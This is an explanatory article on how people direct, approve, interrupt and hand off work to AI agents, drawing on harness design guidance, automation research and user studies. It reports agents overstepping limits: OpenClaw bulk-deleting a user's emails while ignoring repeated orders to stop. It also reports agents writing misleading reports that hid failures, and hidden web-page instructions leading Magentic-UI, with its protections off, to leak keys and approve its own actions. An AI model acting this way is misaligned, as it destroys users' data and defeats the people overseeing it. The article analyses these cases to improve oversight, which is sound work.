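# Controlling AI agents through conversation: how dialogue design affects escalation, handoff and oversight

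## What does it mean to control an agent through conversation?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting on other software. It may read a mailbox, search the web, run code or move money. Unlike a chatbot, whose answers have no effect until a person acts on them, an agent can change the world directly. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists everyday uses such as booking flights and buying groceries. It also describes everyday accidents, in which an agent spends money in ways its user never intended or overwrites the family photos while running code. By late 2026, such agents are on general sale to households and firms. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents doing multi-step jobs at scale, with much of the supervision left to their users.

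People control an AI agent mostly through messages. They state a task in plain language, and the agent replies with a plan and perhaps a question. Later it asks for permission and reports what it did. Controlling an agent through conversation means using such messages to direct, limit, inspect and stop it. Only some of these messages bind the agent, and it is hard to tell which ones without knowing how the agent is built.

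### The model, the tool call and the harness

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot pay a bill on its own, so developers give it descriptions of tools. To use a tool, the model produces a *tool call*, a short structured request that names the tool and fills in its details. A call to a payment tool, for example, might include a supplier, an amount and an account number. Ordinary software reads the request, runs it and returns the result to the model as text. The cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

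That surrounding software is the *harness*. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), guidance from the company that makes the Claude models, includes the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of the model's context in the harness. *Agent Harness in 2026* (2026), a developer's comparison of current products, found no single definition that all vendors follow. The important part for control is that the harness runs the tool calls, so it can block a call or hold it until a person answers.

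The harness also determines what text the model receives. Anthropic explains that the interface to its models is stateless, so the model receives earlier turns of a conversation only if the harness includes them again each time. If a user writes "never pay anyone new without asking me", that instruction reaches the model only while the harness keeps including it, and a long history may be summarised first. If a programmer writes the same rule into the harness, it applies whatever text the model receives.

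### One invoice, eight kinds of message

In an invented example, Ines runs the office of a small joinery. She types an *instruction* to the firm's agent: "Pay this week's Hallam Timber invoice." The agent replies with a *plan* to find the invoice in the mailbox, match it to the purchase order, pay it from the business account and file the receipt. It then sends a *clarifying question*, because Hallam sent two invoices that week: "£1,840 for oak or £312 for delivery?" Ines means the oak. The agent next sends a *report* that the amount matches the purchase order, but the invoice gives a bank account that the firm has never paid before. Ines has no authority over suppliers' bank details, so the agent sends an *escalation* to Marek, the head of finance: "Is the new account genuine? I'll hold the payment until you answer." Marek rings Hallam on the number in his own files and confirms the account.

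At 11.20 an *approval request* with two buttons appears on Ines's screen: "Send £1,840.00 to Hallam Timber, account ending 4471, at 16.00 today." She presses Allow. At 15.40 the workshop tells her that half the boards are split, and she types an *interruption*: "Stop, don't pay this." The agent cancels the queued payment. The dispute with the supplier still has to be settled, so the agent sends a *handoff* to Tom, who buys the firm's timber. It tells him that no money has gone out, that the invoice falls due on the 30th and that Marek has confirmed the new account. It also attaches photographs of the boards and asks him to take the matter over. Tom presses Accept and becomes responsible for the invoice.

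| Message | Who may send it | What it changes | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user, or someone acting with the user's authority | The goal and its limits | The user cannot tell whether work has begun |
| Plan | The agent | Nothing by itself; it gives the user a chance to correct the course early | The agent goes ahead, unless the harness requires a yes |
| Clarifying question | The agent | The agent's information about what the user wants | The agent waits, or guesses and carries on |
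| Approval request | The harness, when the agent proposes an action that needs permission | Whether that one action happens | The action stays blocked, or a timer settles it |
| Report | The agent | What the overseer knows | Work continues |
| Interruption | The user or another overseer | Whether work under way continues, and in what direction | Work continues, perhaps without the sender knowing |
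| Escalation | The agent, or a person who lacks the authority to decide | Who decides a particular point | That point stays open and the task may stall |
| Handoff | The agent to a person, or a person to the agent | Who is responsible for the whole task | The task may have no owner |

The overseer here is whoever must judge the agent's actions. This is often the user, but in a larger organisation it may be an operator, a staff member who receives questions or cases from many agents at once.

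The design choices in the last column vary between products. Anthropic describes a tool that shows the user a question in a window and blocks the agent's loop until the user responds. If an approval request arrives during Ines's lunch, this design delays the payment by an hour. A designer who worries more about delay can let the agent carry on after ten minutes, but then the payment goes through without her approval. Mixed-initiative decision theory addresses whether the agent should ask at all, by weighing the disruption of asking against the harm of acting on a wrong guess.

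Escalation and handoff are easy to confuse because both bring in another person, but only a handoff transfers the job. When the agent escalated to Marek, he settled a single point and the agent kept the job. When it handed off to Tom, he took over the job and responsibility for whatever happened next. If the agent had only asked Tom a question about the split boards, he could have answered it and gone back to work, leaving the invoice with an agent that had no way to resolve the dispute. A full handoff to Marek would have given him an errand when the firm only needed him to make a phone call.

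### Messages that inform and messages that the harness enforces

In the escalation to Marek, the agent wrote that it would hold the payment, but writing this did not prevent the model from producing a payment call in the next step. The box with two buttons did hold the payment, because the harness would not run the call until Ines pressed one of them.

What the harness can enforce depends on how the developer has built the tools. Anthropic contrasts general command-line tools with dedicated ones. A command-line tool lets the model do many things, but the harness receives only a string of text, in the same form whether the command lists files or deletes them. A dedicated tool has named and typed fields, and the harness can "intercept, gate, render, or audit" each use of it. With a dedicated payment tool, the harness can identify a payment, read the amount and account from the call and show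 Ines exactly what will go to the bank. Anthropic suggests reversibility as a good test of which actions to handle this way, and lists calls to outside services as candidates for user confirmation.

Stopping works the same way. If Ines's "Stop" reaches the model only as more text, its effect depends on when the model next reads its input and what it does then. A stop control connected to the harness prevents further tool calls whatever the model produces. Neither kind of stop can recall money that has already left the account, so the joinery's habit of queuing payments until four o'clock mattered as much as Ines's message.

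Reports have a similar weakness because the agent writes them itself. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. The harness can keep a separate log of the calls it ran, so that an overseer doesn't have to rely on the agent's report alone.

It still isn't sensible to have a person approve every action. People who answer approval requests all day look at them less and less closely, a decline known as approval fatigue. Anthropic also tends to advise removing parts of the harness as models improve, arguing that old restrictions reflect weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto-mode" in which a second copy of the model judges whether each command is safe. Anthropic recommends this mode only for tasks where users trust the general direction, and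 it still sees a place for dedicated tools in some high-stakes actions. As a result, a product may keep showing users the same polite sentence after a new version has removed the hard block that enforced it.

### Levels of automation

Engineers studied how much control to leave to machines long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, and examined how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. The ten-level scale usually traced to that report is best known in the version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the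 person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

Levels 5 and 6 can look identical on a screen, with a proposed action and the options yes and no. If the user doesn't answer, the agent takes the action at level 6 but not at level 5. Changing an agent's timeout setting can therefore move it from level 5 to level 6 without changing the wording of any message.

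Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that a single level of automation is too coarse to describe a whole system. They separated four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level. The joinery's agent searched the mailbox and compared documents without asking anyone, but it needed approval before it could pay. Calling it "semi-autonomous" wouldn't tell Ines which steps need approval, which is what she most needs to know.

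### Common ground

The scale describes who acts, but not whether the two parties mean the same thing by "this week's invoice". Psychologists of language call the knowledge that two people share, and know that they share, their common ground. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides the process of adding to it into two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The speaker has not told the listener anything until both phases are complete. Both people must believe that the listener has understood, but only "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

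When the stakes are higher, people need stronger evidence that they have understood each other, and they change how they check. In the British directory-enquiry calls that Clark and Brennan discuss, callers repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because a telephone number is useless unless every digit is right. An approval request that shows the amount and the end of the account number also lets the user check the exact details. If the agent only asks "Shall I go ahead with the payment?", Ines could say yes while thinking of the delivery invoice.

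Clark and Brennan also distinguish four states of a listener: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing but being unsure of the words, being sure of the words but not their meaning, and understanding. Face to face, a speaker can learn a lot from the listener's gaze. An agent that posts a plan in a text window and gets no reply has no evidence of whether the user understood the plan or never noticed it, so a design that treats silence as agreement skips the acceptance phase.

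Bansal and colleagues use "common ground" to mean a working alignment about the user's goals and the process the agent intends to follow. This definition does not depend on whether an agent can hold beliefs, and they do not suggest that agents understand as people do. They emphasize checking, because an agent may misread or ignore even a clearly stated preference. The user therefore needs a way to verify how the agent interpreted the preference before it does anything irreversible.

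### Situation awareness

Two parties can agree completely and both be wrong about the facts. If Marek had not telephoned, Ines and the agent might have shared a perfect understanding of a payment to a fraudster. An overseer's knowledge of the state of affairs is called situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Tom needs to know that the payment was cancelled, understand that the firm therefore still owes a disputed bill, and foresee that Hallam may stop deliveries on the 30th. A handoff message that mentioned only the cancellation would be accurate but would leave him unprepared.

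Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents reduce this awareness. The user shifts from doing the work to receiving information about it, while the agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can properly review them.

### The irony of automation

That argument builds on *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. It describes how designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Both jobs have a flaw.

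Taking over from an automatic process requires skill, which fades without use. An expert operator who has spent months watching the process may be a beginner again by the time it fails, and a failing process takes more skill to control than one running normally. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive in the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

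People are also poor at monitoring. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions one by one in real time if the firm installed it because it decides better or faster than a person. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. The paper's last irony is therefore that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

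How much of this applies to AI agents is partly an open question. Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own. Some of her argument also concerns physical control skills that paying an invoice doesn't require. Her points about knowledge apply more readily. Marek thought to ring the supplier on a number from his own files because he had handled payments himself for years, and a successor who had only ever pressed Allow might not think to do so. Bainbridge raised the same concern about the automated plants of her time, which relied on the skills of former manual operators that later generations could not be expected to have. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that emerging evidence already shows the irony among users of AI agents.

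Bainbridge's remedies depended on whether the process could safely stop. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the machine do it automatically and give the operator time to think. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so reliable automatic responses or people who practise often on simulators must keep it stable. The joinery's agent can stop, so if nobody answers, it can leave the invoice unpaid until morning. A driverless car in moving traffic has no equally simple way to wait.

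## Is conversation a good medium for directing and stopping an agent?

The joinery's agent can safely leave an invoice until morning, but how easily Ines can stop it depends on what she can do from her screen. A *control surface* is any part of an interface through which a person can direct, limit, inspect or stop an agent. In many agent products the main control surface is a text box, whereas in most office software people click and drag things they can see. Researchers were already debating the two approaches when agents could do little more than recommend a film.

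### The 1997 debate

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) excerpts their debates at two conferences that year. Ben Shneiderman argued for *direct manipulation*, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, act in small reversible steps and see each result at once. He showed a plot of 4,700 young offenders by age and days spent waiting for a treatment decision. Many had waited far longer than the 25 days the rules allowed. Some of the dots formed odd rows that looked like a bug, but clicking on them revealed groups of young people from one county, all brought in on the same day on drug charges. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a viewer notices in a tenth of a second.

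His main concern was that talk of intelligent agents would let designers and users blame the machine. People who can see what a system is doing, and predict what it will do next, are willing to take responsibility for the result.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate. Her group had built an online marketplace where a user could give an agent two months to sell a CD for $12, tell it to go no lower than $9, and have it hold out on price until the deadline was near. The agent then haggled on its own. Maes said better controls would not remove the need to delegate. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want a mechanic to do it.

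Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called the two approaches complementary, and said users must be able to bypass an agent and "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman accepted clever algorithms as long as the interface behaved predictably. But Maes had deliberately worked on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. Agents that send money and delete files can do much more harm. Shneiderman's complaint that agent researchers neglected tools for supervision remains relevant. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) revisited the debate with commercial agents and real users, and found usability barriers that still limit delegation and oversight.

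Neither Maes nor Shneiderman was defending chat. Most of Maes's agents took no natural-language input, and Shneiderman listed natural-language products that had already disappeared from the market. Language models have since made typed requests practical, but Shneiderman's arguments about visibility and prediction still stand because they didn't depend on how well a computer processes English.

### What a text box offers and what it hides

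People need almost no training to direct an agent through conversation. Ines can write to the agent much as she would write to a colleague, and she can ask for things that no designer foresaw. Bansal and colleagues compare this with the formal languages of classical planning, in which a user lists the logical conditions that must hold when the task is done. Those languages are precise, but they are harder to use and less expressive. Menus are also less expressive, because Ines could choose "Pay Hallam unless the workshop complains about the boards" only if a designer had included that option.

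Conversation also lets users correct an agent's mistakes. If the agent picks the wrong invoice, Ines can say so in the next message without having to find out where the mistake arose.

One drawback of conversation is that an empty text box doesn't show what the agent can do. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart the features of a well-known dataset about leaves. It charted simulated data because its code tool couldn't access the internet, although ChatGPT could browse the web in another way. A user who knew only that ChatGPT "can browse" would have mistaken the simulated data for the real dataset.

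A chat is also ordered by time, which makes it hard to find out what is currently true. An instruction from nine o'clock may still apply at four, but by then it is several screens up, among reports that no longer matter. Ines has to remember the current rules or scroll back to find them, whereas a settings page would list them together.

Running several agents at once makes this worse. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who sometimes has seven agent terminals open. The setup works, but Adomaitis calls it a remarkably poor interface. The person can't easily see how far each agent has got, or how a decision in one terminal affects the work in another. Adomaitis suggests borrowing from real-time strategy games, in which players oversee many moving units and zoom in where needed.

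### Twelve communication challenges

Bansal and colleagues identify twelve challenges that help show which of these problems better wording could fix and which need a different kind of display. They drew the list from their experience of building agents and from earlier research, so it does not measure how often each problem occurs.

Three challenges concern what the user must get across to the agent: the goal, the preferences to respect, and what to do differently next time. In one case, a user asks for a business trip and gives the destination, preferred airlines and meeting times. The agent plans a holiday instead, booking scenic flights with several layovers, a luxury resort far from the meetings and guided tours. One more sentence in the request could have prevented this, but the user probably thought the purpose of the trip was too obvious to mention. The user would spot the mistake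 much more quickly in a draft itinerary than in a confirmation that the agent has booked everything.

Five other challenges concern what the agent must convey to the user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused and whether it achieved the goal. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a user's social media and reports every draft, schedule change and trend. The agent moves a post to a time that coincides with a sensitive event in the industry. It reports the change, but the user misses the notice among dozens of others, and the post causes a backlash.

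The remaining four apply in both directions: how to help the user verify the agent's behaviour, how to keep that behaviour consistent, how much detail to give, and which past interactions to take into account. The last is easy to underrate. An assistant that works with a scholar for years could draw on all the scholar's papers, old discussions and experimental results. It must pick out the parts relevant to the current request, and the scholar may want to keep some of them out, as people do with private browsing. In a chat, the scholar can also scroll back to an old instruction and reasonably assume that the agent still has it, when the harness may have dropped or summarised it.

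### Magentic-UI: a plan the user can edit

Several of the same researchers went on to build a system that keeps the chat and adds other controls around it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an open-source research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. A task goes through it as follows:

1. The user types a request. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, decides whether the request is clear and asks a question if it isn't.
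2. The Orchestrator writes a plan in plain English. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the specialised agent that will carry it out.
3. The user edits the steps directly, types a correction or asks for a new plan. Nothing runs until the user accepts.
4. During the run, the Orchestrator repeatedly checks progress. It moves to the next step, gives another instruction for the current one, or proposes a new plan that the user must approve.
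5. The user can pause the run or take over the browser, which sits beside the chat. The Orchestrator can also give the user a step, such as a test that blocks automated visitors, but its instructions tell it to try the other agents first.
6. The user receives the answer, with a record of the actions behind it.

A separate *action guard* checks each proposed action before it runs. The developer labels every type of action in advance by whether it is irreversible. Uploading a file is labeled as always irreversible, so the guard asks the user for approval. Scrolling is labeled as never irreversible, so it runs without approval. Clicking a button might be either, so a second language model judges whether that particular click needs approval.

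Accepting a plan doesn't fully constrain the agent. Mozannar and colleagues often saw an agent do more within a step than the step's description called for. The plan records what the user agreed to, but blocking an action outside it requires the guard or a list of permitted websites.

The tests, run in April and May 2025, used the models GPT-4o and o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks with known answers, the system scored 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written plan for each task. The agent asked the simulated user for help in only 10% of tasks, but the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so some of the gain came from it answering the questions itself. A simulated user that ran on a stronger model but had no extra information raised the score to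 42.6%.

Twelve real people then ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing the prices of aquarium passes. They gave the system 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, though only five said they would like to use it often. Seven edited the plan before the run, mostly to add personal preferences. Changes during the run had mixed success, and one participant complained that the agent seemed to have a fixed idea of what to do. Some found it tiresome to have to approve changes they had requested. Another participant noticed that the aquarium prices came from an unofficial site but trusted them anyway. The study had no group that used plain chat, so it cannot show how much the plan editor added.

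In security tests with its normal protections on, the system withstood all 24 attacks the team tried, including fake update notices and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. When the team switched the protections off in a development version, hidden instructions got the agent to leak private access keys, log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. The approval button therefore has to be out of the agent's reach to work as a safeguard.

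### Cocoa: sharing out the steps

Magentic-UI has a planning mode and an execution mode, and it returns to planning when the plan needs to change. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) designed *Cocoa*, a system for scientists that works inside a document, to let people move between planning and execution more freely. They first studied the project documents of nine doctoral students and found that these already held to-do lists, open questions and progress notes, much of the background an agent would need.

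When a researcher calls on the agent, it writes a plan into the document. The researcher can edit the steps, assign each one to the agent or to themselves, and then run them one by one. If the agent's literature search misses an important paper, the researcher can add it to the results before the next step uses them. They can also rerun an earlier step or rewrite the later ones. Four of the twelve people who tried Magentic-UI had asked for a similar feature that would let them change a finished step and continue from there.

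In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, Feng and colleagues found that Cocoa let people steer the agent better than a strong chat system did, and was no harder to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to assign steps to themselves or the agent. The laboratory study is better evidence for editable plans than the Magentic-UI study because it included a comparison with chat. But the tasks centred on research literature, where a bad step mostly wastes time, so the results may not apply to actions that can't simply be redone, such as payments.

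### Experiments that compare chat with other interfaces

*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 73 people did everyday data tasks, such as creating and updating records, in one web application. One group had only the graphical interface, another only a chat agent, and a third both. Among those with an agent, the amount of delegation varied far more between users than between tasks. A designer who decides in advance which tasks belong in chat and which on buttons will therefore probably misjudge many users.

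*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested guidance that appears inside the web page a person is using. In one data-analysis tool, people finished in 192 seconds on average with this guidance, compared with 260 seconds with a chat assistant. The advantage over chat held across the interfaces tested. An autonomous agent was faster still. The experiment is about helping people use software themselves, so it supports Shneiderman's case for visible controls but doesn't show that such controls help people supervise an agent.

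The results for supervision are less encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes people who missed small but important errors in an agent's long activity log. With a redesigned interface, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgements of whether the agent had succeeded were not meaningfully more accurate. This is a concern because a confident overseer has less reason to look again. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents a display for watching and steering many long-running agents. Its user study suggests that the display makes their activity easier to observe, but the group was small and rather uniform, and the steering experiment used an automated manager instead of a person.

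The case for adding structure to chat is stronger for planning than for oversight. People steer an agent better with an editable plan and find things faster on a well-organised screen. It is still unclear whether either helps them catch more of the agent's mistakes.

### Pausing, taking over and watching

An overseer needs some way to intervene before a long task ends, because an agent is more likely to make an error as the number of steps grows. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI engineer who warns that an agent with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over twenty steps. If errors are independent, the agent's chance of completing all twenty steps without one is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%.

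*Computer-use agents*, which operate websites and programs through the same screens that people use, offer three main ways to direct or stop them. A *pause* stops the agent so that it can resume later from the same point. In a *takeover*, the person operates the browser or program while the agent waits. A *watch mode* lets the person follow the agent's actions live and step in at any time. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, combined these with requests for confirmation before actions such as placing an order or sending an email.

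Takeover creates a small communication problem, because the agent may not know what the user changed. Suppose Ines pauses the agent on a payment page, corrects the amount and lets the agent continue. If the agent still relies on what it saw before the pause, it may change the amount back. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a short delay can lead an agent to act on something different from what it checked. Magentic-UI deals with this by showing users that they are in control and asking them to tell the agent about anything they change.

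A more basic difficulty with watching an agent is knowing when to step in. Elapsed time is one clue. On a set of web tasks, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its failed runs took 237, probably because it kept trying new approaches when it was stuck. But other mistakes look just like normal progress.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested whether people supervising an agent notice *dark patterns*, designs that steer people into choices they may not want. They built 16 websites with one dark pattern each, such as a consent box already ticked or a page implying that users had to open an account. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised the agent Operator on the other eight.

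Supervising an agent generally led to better outcomes than working alone. In the rates Tang and colleagues published, people supervising an agent avoided ten of the 16 patterns more often, did equally well on four and did worse on two, although the paper counts 14 as improved. Only about eleven people faced each pattern in each condition, so one person's result changes a rate by about nine percentage points.

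When Operator was tested on its own, it either avoided the pattern or stopped to ask the user in all 16 tasks. The people supervising it had the lowest success rates in the five tasks where it had stopped to ask.

| Pattern | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Options selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
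| Account that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

This suggests that the weak point was often the person the agent had handed the decision to. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because participants watched recordings and letting the video play on counted as approval, whereas a real confirmation box would have required a click. But many products also let an agent continue unless somebody objects.

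In interviews, several participants described looking only at the product the agent had picked and missing the manipulation around the others. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and sometimes missing an action while they did so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. When asked, participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative 66% of the time while supervising and 59% while working alone. They were safer when supervising partly because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even if they had not identified the trick.

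Tang and colleagues recommend marking on the page itself what the agent has checked, so people don't have to divide their attention between two panels. They also want control to pass in both directions, with the agent raising doubts and the person free to take over at any time. Both proposals assume the agent will yield when the person steps in.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. This time she noticed a problem within minutes but couldn't stop it.

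Yue's real inbox was much larger. Reading it produced more text than the model could process at once, so the system used *compaction*, replacing the long history with a shorter summary and continuing from that. Yue says the agent lost her original instruction in the process. The agent began moving old messages to the trash in bulk.

Yue was watching on her phone. At six o'clock she asked the agent what it was doing. A minute later she told it not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, and at 6.03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all its processes on the machine. The agent agreed that it had broken her instruction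 and promised that it wouldn't happen again.

Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives the number as hundreds of emails. The agent's commands refer to a list of messages to keep and a cut-off date, which fits the smaller figure better.

Two controls failed here, for different reasons. The first was the instruction to wait, which existed only as text in the conversation and so could be lost in compaction. Weeks of success on the test inbox did not reveal this risk because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Even without compaction, the instruction would have depended on the model following it every time.

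The second was the order to stop, and these accounts don't establish why it failed. The messages may have waited in a queue while commands were running, or they may have reached the model without changing what it did next. A looping command could also have kept deleting without any further decision from the model. Killing the processes avoided all these possible problems because it shut down the software that carried out the commands, and Yue needed a way to do that from her phone.

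### Limits that hold without the model's cooperation

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the incident as evidence that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily enforced. *Overreach* here means an action beyond what the person asked for. Yan contrasts such instructions with rules that the application itself enforces. Claude Code, for instance, lets users allow or deny particular commands, or require the agent to ask first.

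Yan's prototype shows how such a rule can work. A small program sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent connects to a new tool, the program uses a language model to label what the tool can do, such as spending money or deleting something. When the agent later tries to use the tool, the program looks up the user's rule for that label and forwards the call, blocks it or asks the user. The rule is stored outside the conversation, so compaction can't remove it.

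The labelling model can still mislabel a tool, and the right rule may then not be applied. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the model agreed with human reviewers about the main action 90% of the time. OpenClaw's deletions would have been a difficult case because they went through a general command line rather than a dedicated tool.

A simpler limit would have been enough for Yue's task. She wanted suggestions, which an agent can make with read-only access. If her email provider had blocked the agent from changing the mailbox, the lost instruction would have done no harm. This limit does not work when the task requires the dangerous action. Ines's agent must be able to pay suppliers, so she still needs the approval box and a stop control connected to the harness.

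It is less clear how reliably agents obey a typed order to stop. Yue's four messages are a single case. Participants in the Magentic-UI study found that the agent sometimes ignored changes they made during a run, but a change of plan is a subtler request than an order to stop. Tang and colleagues used recordings, so they could not test whether Operator would have obeyed. *AgentGUI* leaves experiments with live human steering to future work. A direct test would send the order at different points in a task, including just after compaction and in the middle of a long command, and count how many actions the agent still carried out.

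## What do team studies and published guidelines say about coordination between people and agents?

Most messages in a long task pass on a fact that somebody else needs, and orders to stop are rare. The task can go wrong just because a fact arrives late. Researchers who study crews say that a teammate *pushes* information by offering it before anyone asks, and *pulls* it by asking. The joinery's agent pushed when it reported that Hallam's invoice gave an unfamiliar bank account. If the agent had not reported this, Ines could have pulled the fact only by thinking to ask.

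### An artificial pilot in a human crew

Some of the most detailed experiments on pushing and pulling information predate today's language models. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) put an artificial pilot in a crew of three that flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. For each target, the navigator sent the pilot the details, the pilot and the photographer agreed on a height and speed that suited the camera, and the photographer told both of them whether the picture was good. They communicated by text chat while the drone kept moving.

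The pilot was a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and attention. It had a vocabulary of 58,000 words but couldn't handle the full range of ordinary language, so its crewmates used a template to write to it. In 120 trial runs with simple software partners, it scored 889 for individual pilot performance, compared with an average of about 765 for novice human pilots.

The researchers then compared 30 teams. Some had the synthetic pilot, some had a novice human pilot, and the rest had an experimenter who flew the drone and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment.

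| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score, out of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates among the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Teams with the synthetic pilot had about the same overall scores as teams of novices, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But they were less efficient at each target, and the synthetic pilot's own score was far lower than it had been with software partners. Breakdowns may explain part of that drop. In four missions the program stopped interacting with its crew, and the researchers had to estimate the missing team scores. Even so, the drop is a reason to be cautious about tests that use simulated people, including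 Magentic-UI's.

The experimenter's teams scored 60% higher than the novice teams and were the only ones to improve over the missions. Cooke and colleagues think the crew picked up good timing from the pilot without instruction. But the experimenter was also a more expert pilot, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from communication.

The synthetic pilot's teams gave fewer status updates than the novice teams, and they also seem to have asked for less information, making 5.5 inquiries about each other's status in the first mission against the novice teams' 14.2. The report describes them as pulling more than they pushed, based on the fewer updates and on how often they repeated their requests. By the fifth mission, the novice teams' inquiries had fallen by almost half, to 7.4, while the synthetic pilot's teams were still at 5.8. The researchers take this lack of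 change as a sign that the synthetic pilot's teams weren't learning to coordinate without asking.

An agent can push too many messages. In a hypothetical example from Bansal and colleagues, a social media agent pushed so many notices that its user missed the important one. The experimenter's script instead tied each message to a target the crew was about to reach.

An earlier experiment in the same series isolated the effect of people's expectations. All 20 crews had a human pilot, but the researchers told half of them that the pilot was a computer. The two groups performed almost identically, with average team scores of 256 and 259. Crews told that the pilot was synthetic made more suggestions, 696 against 511, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. They also rated the pilot as a better teammate and were keener to work with it again. Because the label raised ratings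 without raising performance, design guidelines based on what users say call for some caution. The label may not have convinced everyone, since 90% later answered yes to a leading question about whether they had suspected a human.

People may also volunteer less information to an agent when it most needs it. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues had two participants work with a supposed AI played by a researcher. When conditions in the simulated flight deteriorated, the two people volunteered more information to each other and trusted each other more, but both measures fell between the people and the "AI".

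### Making advertisements with an agent

By October 2024 a language model could act as the teammate without a template. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, paired 2,234 Americans at random with either another participant or an agent running on GPT-4o, and didn't tell them which. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, in a shared workspace with a chat panel beside it. The agent could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad. Every ten seconds the software prompted the model to act or wait.

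People working with an agent sent 56% more messages than people working with a human partner, and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. More of their messages were about the task and fewer were social. The agent wrote 58% of the text on average, while a human partner wrote half.

They also submitted 50% more ads per person than human pairs, which contain two people. The published totals imply just under six ads from a person with an agent and between seven and eight from two people together, so the agent replaced much, but not all, of a second worker's output.

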